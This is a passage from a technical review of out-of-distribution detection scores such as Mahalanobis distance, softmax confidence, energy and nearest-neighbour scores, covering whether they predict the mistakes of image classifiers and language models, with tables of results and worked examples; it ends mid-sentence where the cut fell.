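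The extra layer can also make detection of new objects worse. For EVA02-S14, another vision transformer, the AUROCs were:

| OOD images | Mahalanobis++ | MM++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, corrupted | 0.752 | 0.893 |
| ImageNet classes, artistic renderings | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| NINCO, unfamiliar objects | 0.884 | 0.821 |
| OpenImage-O, unfamiliar objects | 0.961 | 0.875 |

A developer who mainly wants to detect new objects would do better to score only the penultimate layer of this network. MM++ has the better average over all six OOD datasets in this test, but four of them contain altered images of familiar classes.

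### Layers in language models

Language-model detectors have no standard layer to score. Some use the final layer, some use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and others combine all layers. The final layer's activations have to determine the next token, so they may keep less information about a prompt's topic or purpose than the middle layers do. That is a reason to test the middle layers, but it doesn't show that they work better for detection.

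Few studies compare layers systematically. Rai and colleagues cite *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2024) as challenging the reliance on the final layer for text, but most recent layer studies cover only images. Karmacharya and colleagues call this restriction to images the most significant limitation of their own work. The image results may not apply to text, because the early layers of a language model process words and grammar instead of edges and textures.

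Language models also increase the risk of choosing a detector in hindsight, because there are more options to try. A developer who tries 32 layers, three ways of combining tokens and three scores is comparing 288 detectors. The detector that does best on one set of unfamiliar prompts may do so because of something peculiar to that set, such as unusual formatting. Testing it on a different set can reveal this.

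## Can features reveal a difference the network never learned?

A score computed from activations cannot separate two inputs that have the same activation, whatever its formula. Li and colleagues start from this fact and argue that the standard scores answer the wrong question. A developer wants to know whether an input comes from another distribution. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores measure whether its activation is atypical, and scores based on the logits measure whether the network is unsure which label to assign. (The second description fits MSP better than energy, which mostly follows the top logit.)

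The answers often agree, which is why the scores do well on many benchmarks. Li and colleagues argue that if the network has only learned to tell its training classes apart, a better scoring formula cannot remove the disagreements.

### Dogs with the features of cats

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of test images correctly. When they used dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network needs only features that most animals share to separate cats from two kinds of vehicle. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs lay almost exactly on top of the cats.

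Confidence can fail in the same way. When a smaller network that had learned only cars and trucks was shown dogs, it labeled them "truck" about as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

The activations of dogs and cats may still have differed in the dog experiment. The plot shows only two of the 512 directions, and a low AUROC means only that the Mahalanobis score missed any difference in the others. Finding out whether there was a difference requires looking for one with examples of both animals.

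### How much do the activations contain?

Using networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the penultimate-layer activations of ImageNet images from those of OOD images, then tested it on held-out images from both groups. Real detectors can't train on the OOD images they will face, so they treat the classifier's AUROC as a ceiling for every feature score and call the remaining error irreducible. The hardest OOD set was ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K images that don't overlap in meaning with ImageNet's thousand classes. On this set, the error was over 5% even for the largest network, a version of DINOv2.

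However, the ceiling applies only to linear classifiers. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, the OOD points lay on both sides of the familiar classes. A linear classifier that uses only the informative dimension has an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance to the nearest class separates the two groups almost perfectly. A nonlinear score could therefore beat the ceiling, and so could one that uses earlier layers. The 5% is good evidence that information is missing or hard to extract, but it isn't a proven minimum.

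A larger part of the error came from directions that don't help with detection. Li and colleagues pooled familiar and OOD activations, found the main directions of variation, and computed the Mahalanobis score using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier.

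The useful directions depended on the OOD data. In a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM, which are designed to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions using only familiar data, gave little or no improvement on the transformers. Li and colleagues did not include the unit-length scaling that helped most networks in Müller and Hein's tests, so a developer may be able to recover some of the lost performance this way without OOD examples.

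### Different without being atypical

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives an example of activations that contain a difference the scores miss. The paper measures how activations in classifiers of scanned documents and forum posts change when parts of the network are switched off. For posts about Mac hardware, a topic left out of training, a linear classifier trained with labels had an AUROC of 0.88, while detectors fitted only to familiar posts scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

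A mistake in the same study produced an even larger gap. One test counted memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the reference data contained them. The linear classifier separated memos from the other documents perfectly, while a Mahalanobis score on the same measurements had an AUROC of 0.326. After Balachandran removed memos from both the training and the reference data, the score's AUROC rose to 0.911. The first AUROC was low because the test wrongly labeled memos as OOD. The score had correctly ranked them as familiar, because a class that is easy to tell apart from the others can still be typical of the reference data.

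### Familiar images with uncertain labels

Many photographs in ImageNet show objects from several of its classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug. A network may reasonably divide its probability among the possible labels, which gives the image a low MSP even though it is in-distribution. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images. Logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

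The opposite error occurs when an unfamiliar image fits one class well. On photographs of striped surfaces, all the logit-based scores performed about as well as chance. MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD datasets. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest DINOv2 network still had an FPR95 of 56.2%, compared with 77.4% for a ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MSP missed 95.6% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset of the same kind built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the change is a covariate shift and the model may answer many of these examples correctly, which makes the high miss rate weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. MSP also missed 82.6% of the examples from QNLI, a dataset for a different task about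 questions and answers.

Bayesian methods try to separate uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about the network's weights. Uncertainty about the weights shrinks as the network is trained on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs can still appear. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training data grew.

### Why a better fit can detect worse

Whether an input is more likely to be familiar or OOD depends on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of OOD inputs. Familiar data can be used to estimate only $p_{\text{in}}$, so modeling it more accurately does not by itself avoid these problems. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise argue that the principled test is a ratio of likelihoods.

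Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Suppose the detector models the familiar data as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and flags inputs far from $\mu$. The correct value, $\mu = 0$, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving $\mu$ toward minus infinity makes the model arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the score then ranks larger inputs as less familiar. This improves detection only because the OOD inputs tend to be larger than the familiar ones. If their mean were −2, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.08.

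The same conflict appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance in the Mahalanobis score with one that has equal variance in every direction. The fit to familiar images got worse at each step, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. A better fit therefore doesn't guarantee better detection. This result doesn't hold for all data, however. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the full covariance did better than ordinary distance.

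A developer could instead train the network to put unfamiliar inputs in an extra class, as Abbas and colleagues did with text. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Training on cups and skyscrapers helped only with unfamiliar inputs similar to them.

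### What can familiar examples alone teach a detector?

Learning theory asks a related question about detectors in general. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the problem learnable for a family of distributions if some algorithm approaches the best possible result as it receives more familiar examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

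Here $S$ is a set of $n$ familiar examples, $A(S)$ is the detector the algorithm builds from them, $R_D$ is a detector's expected loss on a mixture $D$ of familiar and OOD inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available detectors. The same bound $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every mixture in the family.

If the family contains all distributions, OOD detection is not learnable except in trivial cases, because the in-distribution and OOD data can overlap. When an input could come from either distribution, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are in that region, and in-distribution examples contain no information about that.

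Fang and colleagues prove that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, the detection problem is learnable for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a small CIFAR image can take $256^{3072}$ forms, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

Detection is much easier if every OOD input is guaranteed to be more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector can then safely accept anything within $\tau$ of a stored familiar example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. Fang and colleagues use this condition to define far-OOD detection. They show that the nearest-neighbor score succeeds there with enough data, provided that the input space is closed and bounded and the familiar classes are learnable. They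 leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Even then, OOD detection is not learnable in general just because the familiar and OOD distributions don't overlap. It becomes learnable, even without a gap between them, if the familiar densities, or the OOD densities, are all sufficiently smooth. A smooth density that is high at one point cannot drop to zero immediately beside it, so a detector can treat nearby inputs alike.

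These theorems concern the space in which the detector works. Dogs and cats may be well separated as images, but that separation doesn't help a feature score if the network maps them to overlapping activations. The theorems therefore describe limits on what any detector can learn from familiar examples, while Li and colleagues identify a different obstacle with their dog experiment, in which the network may have discarded a difference that is obvious in the images.

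### Does richer pretraining help?

A network that has learned to recognize many kinds of objects is less likely to discard the relevant difference, as Li and colleagues accept. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected OOD images better, although results varied more above about 75% accuracy. Some of the best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, so the classes in ImageNet-OOD, like those in SSB-Hard, were probably not new to them. Barkley and colleagues' results with frozen networks also show that scale helps. The dog experiment used only three classes and no pretraining, so it is close to a worst case.

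Pretraining helps more with some differences than with others. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. Since every training image is an X-ray, being an X-ray doesn't help predict the label. The paper proves that a representation compressed to the minimum needed for the labels contains no information about the domain. Real networks don't compress this completely. A ResNet fine-tuned on single-domain data had an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains, which is poor but far from a total loss of information.

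Nearest-neighbor distances in a pretrained network without fine-tuning reduced this figure to 0.9%. But on new classes from the same domain, the FPR95 was 79.7%, worse than the fine-tuned ResNet's 61.8%. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with the Mahalanobis score of a pretrained network, which had an FPR95 of 1.1% on other domains and 81.2% on new classes. The pretrained features made it easy to detect images that were not X-rays, but not X-rays that showed a condition missing from the training data. To cover both cases, they first filter inputs with the pretrained network and then apply a score from the fine-tuned one.

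### Should the detector look for mistakes instead?

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose instead that a detector should accept an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, regardless of which distribution the input comes from. This target is close to Guérin and colleagues' idea of a model's scope.

In their experiments with artistic renderings of ImageNet's classes, they set the threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images.

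| Network | Renderings classified correctly | Renderings accepted by MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP, with a ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% |

If a detector is supposed to reject every rendering, CLIP gives the worse result, although it classifies far more of them correctly. If the detector is supposed to accept every rendering, it accepts many that the classifier mislabels. With CLIP, MSP accepted at least 32% of the renderings even though their predicted labels were wrong. Averly and Chao therefore call the question of whether to reject covariate shift "ill-posed" unless one specifies the classifier. Under their definition, MSP often separated right from wrong answers better than newer scores did, on both familiar and altered images.

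Under this definition, the objection that uncertainty isn't the same as being OOD no longer applies, because uncertainty about the label is relevant to predicting mistakes. But the definition doesn't help with the dogs. If a dog and a cat have identical activations, the network labels both "cat" and their feature scores are identical, although only the cat's label is right.

Sometimes developers want to detect atypical activations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to define what counts as OOD. In their example, a dataset has 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model of how common each breed is could rate a typical dog as 100 times less familiar than a typical cat, which is useless for finding other animals but reasonable for finding rare breeds.

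If an image classifier's activations at some layer are identical for a dog and a tested cat, all later layers compute the same result for both. The tests covered that computation, so the dog is less of a concern to someone checking whether testing covered the network's internal state. But the tests don't show that the result is right for a dog. In a language model, later layers also read the activations of earlier tokens, so a match at the last token alone doesn't guarantee the same response.

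## Do the scores predict an image classifier's mistakes?

A high OOD score predicts a mistake when the image shows something outside the classifier's classes, because any label is then wrong. When the image shows one of those classes, in its usual form or altered, softmax confidence (MSP) usually predicts mistakes better than the Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor or energy score.

### Far from the data or close to a boundary

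Suppose a classifier's activation is a single number, normally distributed within each of two equally common classes, with means of −1.5 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. An image with an activation of 0 is only 1.5 standard deviations from either mean, so its Mahalanobis score is ordinary, but either label has a 50% chance of being wrong. An image with an activation of 5 is 3.5 standard deviations from the nearest mean, so a detector would probably flag it. But if it belongs to one of the two classes, the classifier's label is almost certainly right, because the nearer class is about three million times as likely as the other.

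Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compare the best possible rules for the two tasks. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, the best rule for avoiding mistakes on familiar classes rejects an input when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) < 1 - c$$

The best rule for detecting OOD inputs, which make up a share $\pi$ of all inputs, rejects when

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} < \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

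The second rule doesn't use the labels. The two rules agree on unfamiliar images that fall between classes, which helps explain why MSP is a decent baseline for both tasks. They disagree on images like the one at 5.

The energy score has a further disadvantage here, because an image that fits two classes equally well can easily get a score typical of familiar images. Zhu and colleagues measured how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones on ordinary test images. For a 110-layer ResNet, replacing MSP with energy lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.85 to 0.77 on CIFAR-100. Energy also did worse than MSP on ImageNet.

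### What a perfect OOD detector leaves behind

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 familiar images, of which it misclassifies 200, and 1,000 foreign images that show none of its classes. A person can check 1,000 of these images, and the classifier answers the rest. A perfect OOD detector sends all the foreign images to the person, so the classifier answers all the familiar images and gets 20% of them wrong.

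Another detector sends the person all 200 misclassified familiar images but only 800 of the foreign ones. The classifier then labels the other 800 familiar images correctly and the other 200 foreign images wrongly, so the error rate is again 20%. The second detector is worse by the usual OOD measures, since it misses 20% of the foreign images and flags 20% of the familiar ones. But no detector could achieve a lower error rate than these two, because the classifier would mislabel 1,200 images and the person can check only 1,000.

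The two detectors give different results if the person can check 1,200 images. The perfect OOD detector then has to add 200 familiar images more or less at random, so the error rate stays at about 20%. The second detector can reduce it to zero if it ranks the remaining foreign images next. If no foreign images arrive, the perfect OOD detector doesn't help.

For this reason, Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops. In their experiments, comparing monitors as OOD detectors did not reliably identify the one best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and notes that even the training data, which OOD tests treat as safe, often contains images the classifier gets wrong. However, this standard requires correct labels for the test images, while an OOD test only requires knowing which dataset each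 image came from.

### Measuring errors among the answers a system keeps

In selective classification, a classifier answers only the inputs whose scores fall on the safe side of a threshold and declines the rest. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold varies gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

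Suppose a classifier labels four images and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer ranks third in order of confidence, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4 as coverage grows from one image to four, and the AURC is the average of these, about 0.15. A perfect ranking puts the wrong answer last, which lowers the AURC to about 0.06. The AURC is still above zero because the mistake counts at full coverage. Researchers who want to assess only the ranking subtract this minimum and report the excess AURC.

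### The softmax baseline across kinds of shift

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores that different research groups had been testing in different ways. They used six datasets, including wildlife photographs, microscope images of tissue and house numbers. The test images included ordinary ones, corrupted ones, new classes, and new subclasses, such as a kind of ape not seen in training, for a classifier that has an ape class. The scores included MSP, the top logit, the Mahalanobis score, several scores that average over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, and three methods that train the network to estimate its own reliability. They did not test the energy or nearest-neighbor scores, but energy usually behaves much like the top logit.

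The table gives some of the AURCs for a vision transformer as average error rates. In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images the network misclassified, so that these tests would measure only how well a score handles new classes.

| Test images | MSP | Top logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, familiar | 0.19% | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 10.5% | 12.0% | 15.9% |
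| CIFAR-100, familiar | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| House numbers, with some digits as new classes | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

MSP did best in all four rows where every image belongs to one of the network's classes, and the Mahalanobis score did best in two of the three rows with new classes. Across the whole study, MSP or a version averaged over repeated runs was the best or close to the best everywhere except on new classes. None of the newer methods beat MSP across the full range of shifts.

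MSP did this well partly because Jaeger and colleagues computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers. With the usual 32-bit numbers, many high confidences round to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of predictions and lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Comparisons that use 32-bit numbers may therefore make MSP look worse than it is.

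### Better OOD detection at the expense of error detection

When a detector flags a familiar image that the classifier got wrong, an OOD test counts a false alarm, even though the flag would have prevented a mistake. A score can therefore do better on the test by making misclassified images look more like correctly classified ones. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the energy score did this. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used iNaturalist photographs as OOD data. Energy beat MSP at separating the OOD photographs from all the familiar images because it gave the misclassified ones lower scores. It was no better than MSP at separating the OOD photographs from the correctly classified images.

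Their remedy, SIRC, keeps MSP as the main score and increases it when a second score is unusual. With the sign changed so that higher values mean less trustworthy, it is

$$(1 - \text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-(S - a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma$$

Here $S$ is a measure of familiarity, such as the negative of ViM's residual, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on familiar images. Suppose the MSP is 0.9. If $S$ is average, the second factor is 1.05 and the score is 0.105, close to the 0.1 that MSP alone would give. If $S$ is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4 and the score rises to 0.84. SIRC therefore ranks images almost entirely by MSP unless $S$ is far below average.

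The table shows what each method misses when the threshold lets 95% of correctly classified images through. The OOD figures are averages over nine datasets.

| Score | Misclassified images missed | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, MSP with residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |

SIRC also does almost as well as its first score alone when the second score is useless. When the OOD images were from colonoscopies, the residual alone missed nearly all of them. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy, missed 44.6%, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. A version of SIRC based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities missed 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for the entropy alone.

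### Which image should be rejected first?

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best score for handling both problems is a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = r(x) + \mu\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The first term, $r(x)$, is the probability that the classifier is wrong about $x$ if $x$ is familiar. The weight $\mu$ depends on how common OOD inputs are and on the penalty for accepting one. If accepting an OOD image carries the same penalty as an ordinary mistake and rejecting it carries none, $\mu$ is the number of OOD images per familiar image.

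Suppose image A has a 40% chance of being misclassified and is equally likely under the familiar and OOD distributions, while image B has a 1% chance of being misclassified and is 30 times as likely under the OOD distribution. With one OOD image per 100 familiar ones, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.31, so A should be rejected first. With one per 10, A scores 0.5 and B scores 3.01, so B should be rejected first, and no fixed ranking is right in both cases.

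Franc and colleagues constructed a case in which the best OOD detector was the worst error detector of the three single scores they compared. Three familiar classes follow overlapping Gaussian distributions centered at about −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs are concentrated around 3. Most classification errors occur near the class boundaries at about 0 and 2, but the ideal OOD detector rejects inputs around 3, where familiar inputs are easy to classify. With thresholds set to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, the ideal OOD detector had an error rate of 15.7% on the familiar inputs it accepted. Combining its score with the ideal error detector's score, using a suitable weight, reduced the error rate to 13.3%. The ideal error detector alone couldn't meet the limit on OOD inputs.

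This example shows that the conflict is possible, but it doesn't show that the conflict is usually severe. Combining the scores helped much less on real images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the error rate on accepted familiar images was 0.676% for MSP, 0.665% for the nearest-neighbor score and 0.652% for the two together.

### Using two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each task its own threshold, so the system accepts an image only if an OOD score marks it as familiar enough and its MSP is high enough. They tested this with DeiT-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet and the OOD datasets from OpenOOD. The table gives AURCs as average error rates, counting every accepted OOD image as an error. The near-OOD and far-OOD columns can't be compared because their test sets contain different numbers of OOD images.

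| Score | Near-OOD, alone | Near-OOD, with MSP | Far-OOD, alone | Far-OOD, with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.1% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Mahalanobis | 25.2% | 22.6% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| Nearest neighbor | 26.1% | 22.9% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| Energy | 35.6% | 24.1% | 21.4% | 9.8% |

Used alone, none of the three scores beat MSP. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP cut the average error rate by about 20% on far-OOD images but by only 6% on near-OOD ones. Adding the energy score helped very little, probably because it and MSP are computed from the same logits.

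These gains are upper limits because, at each level of coverage, the calculation uses the pair of thresholds that does best on the test data, so a pair can never do worse than MSP alone. The gains also nearly disappear at the single best operating point. Li, Sha and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly labeled against the share of familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly. On far-OOD images, the best F1 was 79.1% with MSP alone and 79.3% with the Mahalanobis score added.

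Thresholds chosen in advance can also transfer poorly to other OOD data. In a test on CIFAR-100, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds for MSP and ReAct with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then replaced CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits. Used together, the two scores had an F1 of 26.0%, against 24.4% for MSP alone, but the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%.

### Finding mistakes when every image is altered

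In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied 77 covariate shifts of ImageNet: 75 combinations of corruption type and strength, a set of artistic renderings, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify. Every image belongs to one of ImageNet's classes. Each test contains only shifted images, so a score has to rank the misclassified images above the correctly classified ones, not just detect the shift. The table gives the average AUROC for this ranking.

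| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |

MSP predicted mistakes best on all three networks. On the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score did worse than chance: images the network classified correctly tended to score as less familiar than those it got wrong. Yahiaoui and colleagues had found that the same formula was among the better OOD detectors on this type of network. Scaling the activations to unit length raised the AUROC only to 0.456, still below chance, so differences in activation length are not the main cause.

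MSP has limits too, as its AUROC on ImageNet-A fell to 0.68 for the vision transformer and 0.55 for a ResNet-50. The scores may also fail to detect mild shifts. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that post-hoc scores detected small covariate shifts poorly and larger ones better.

Shin and Kim then asked what activations could add to MSP. They found that most distance scores mainly measure how well an activation fits a class, which MSP already reflects. Their detector, CANARY, removes the directions in which the activations of correctly classified training images vary most, usually 512 of them. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It converts this distance and MSP to percentiles and combines them, with most of the weight on MSP.

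Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat MSP by AUROC in 379 of 385 tests, and its largest loss was 0.0002. Its gains were also small, with average AUROC rising from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4. The gains were larger where MSP ranked ordinary ImageNet images less well, so a developer can estimate the benefit before having any shifted images.

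A detector can also be unreliable because its verdict on an input changes with the sample of reference data, which neither OOD tests nor error tests measure. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) examines this effect. The scores' ranking for stability was almost the reverse of their ranking for predicting misclassifications.

Neither MSP nor distances can detect a mistake when an altered image produces an activation typical of the wrong class in every direction. The network is then confident, and CANARY finds close neighbors among that class's correctly classified images. Shin and Kim suggest adding information from outside the activations, such as measurements of the raw image.

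## Do the scores predict a language model's wrong answers?

Distance scores can predict a language model's mistakes fairly well when they compare its response with correct answers to almost the same question. With broader reference data, they mainly identify kinds of text that the model handles badly, and they are much worse at finding wrong answers to familiar requests.

### Ranking summaries and translations

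In an early systematic test, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied one model that summarizes BBC news and another that translates English into French. They averaged the last-layer activations over the tokens of the input, did the same for the output, and computed a relative Mahalanobis distance for each average. These models have no classes, so the distance compares the fit to the training texts with the fit to general web text:

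$$D_{\text{rel}}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_{\text{web}})^\top\Sigma_{\text{web}}^{-1}(z-\mu_{\text{web}})$$

A positive score means that the text is closer to web text than to the training texts.

Perplexity was a poor detector of articles from other publishers. On news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, its AUROC was 0.42, so the model's summaries of these articles usually had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC ones. The relative distance of the output had an AUROC of 0.96. A common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can have low perplexity but is useless as a summary.

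Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict quality. People rated 100 summaries from each of four sources: BBC news, CNN and *Daily Mail* news, Reddit stories and chat conversations. The ratings for translations came from an automatic measure. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that a score ranks in the same order as the ratings minus the share it ranks in the opposite order.

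| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar only | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Distance of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

On BBC articles, the distances were almost no help in predicting which summaries were good. They predicted quality much better when all four sources were mixed, probably because the model wrote worse summaries for some sources and the distances differed between sources.

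A score can correlate with summary quality even if it can't separate good summaries from bad ones within any source. Suppose half of the summaries are of news and half are of chats, and the news summary is better in 80% of mixed pairs, which have one of each. A score that ranks every chat as less familiar than every news article, but is random within each group, has a correlation of 0.6 on mixed pairs and 0 on the rest. Half of all pairs are mixed, so the overall correlation is 0.3.

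When the sources were mixed, adding the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance worked better than using either score alone. When a system withheld the summaries with the worst combined scores, the remaining ones had higher ratings than with either score alone, whatever share it withheld in nearly all cases. The system withheld Reddit and chat summaries first and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total. For translations, distance alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65% of outputs.

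### Comparing a response with correct solutions

In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) used a much narrower comparison. They took 100 problem templates from each of three datasets, covering school math, finance and engineering, and generated 1,000 variations of each template, all with the same solution steps. For example, a template might ask how long someone needs to peel and cook some shrimp, and its variations would change the name, the food and the numbers.

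For each template, they collected up to 200 of the model's correct responses to other variations. They averaged each response's activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and fitted a Gaussian to the averages. A new response's score is its Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. The table gives AUROCs for separating Llama-3.1-8B's wrong responses from its right ones.

| Score computed from the response | School math | Finance | Engineering |
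|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Edit distance | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Mondorf and colleagues computed the AUROC within each template and then averaged, so differences in difficulty between templates could not inflate the Mahalanobis score's result. Across seven models, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. These results don't depend on an accurate estimate of the full covariance matrix, because two hundred responses are far too few to provide one in 4,096 dimensions.

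Perplexity was slightly worse than chance because wrong responses tended to have lower perplexity than right ones. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that each token can be likely given the ones before it even when the whole claim is false. Other measures of confidence sometimes worked better. For Llama-3.1-70B on school math, a measure of how concentrated the next-token probabilities are had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.87 for the Mahalanobis score.

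Edit distance counts the words, numbers and symbols that must change to turn a response into the most similar correct one. It predicted wrong answers almost as well as the Mahalanobis score without using any activations, so much of the evidence of an error is visible in the text. In a problem about copying an alphabet, for example, the response with a high Mahalanobis score confused the 26 letters with 26 repetitions. Responses with intermediate scores typically contained smaller arithmetic errors.

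The Mahalanobis score also helped find problems that the model gets wrong. Mondorf and colleagues repeatedly changed names and numbers in the school math problems, keeping the changes that led to the most distant responses. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower on the variations tried in this search than on the original problems, compared with 2.2 points lower on the same number of random variations.

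### Measuring factual errors token by token

Averaging activations over a whole response works much worse when the questions vary. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eleven datasets of questions and summaries. On most of them, rejecting responses based on the Mahalanobis distance of their average activation worked about as well as rejecting them at random.

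Their alternative computes a distance $D(z_t)$ for each token $t$ of the response and averages the distances. If both methods use the same mean and covariance, the results for a response of $L$ tokens are related by

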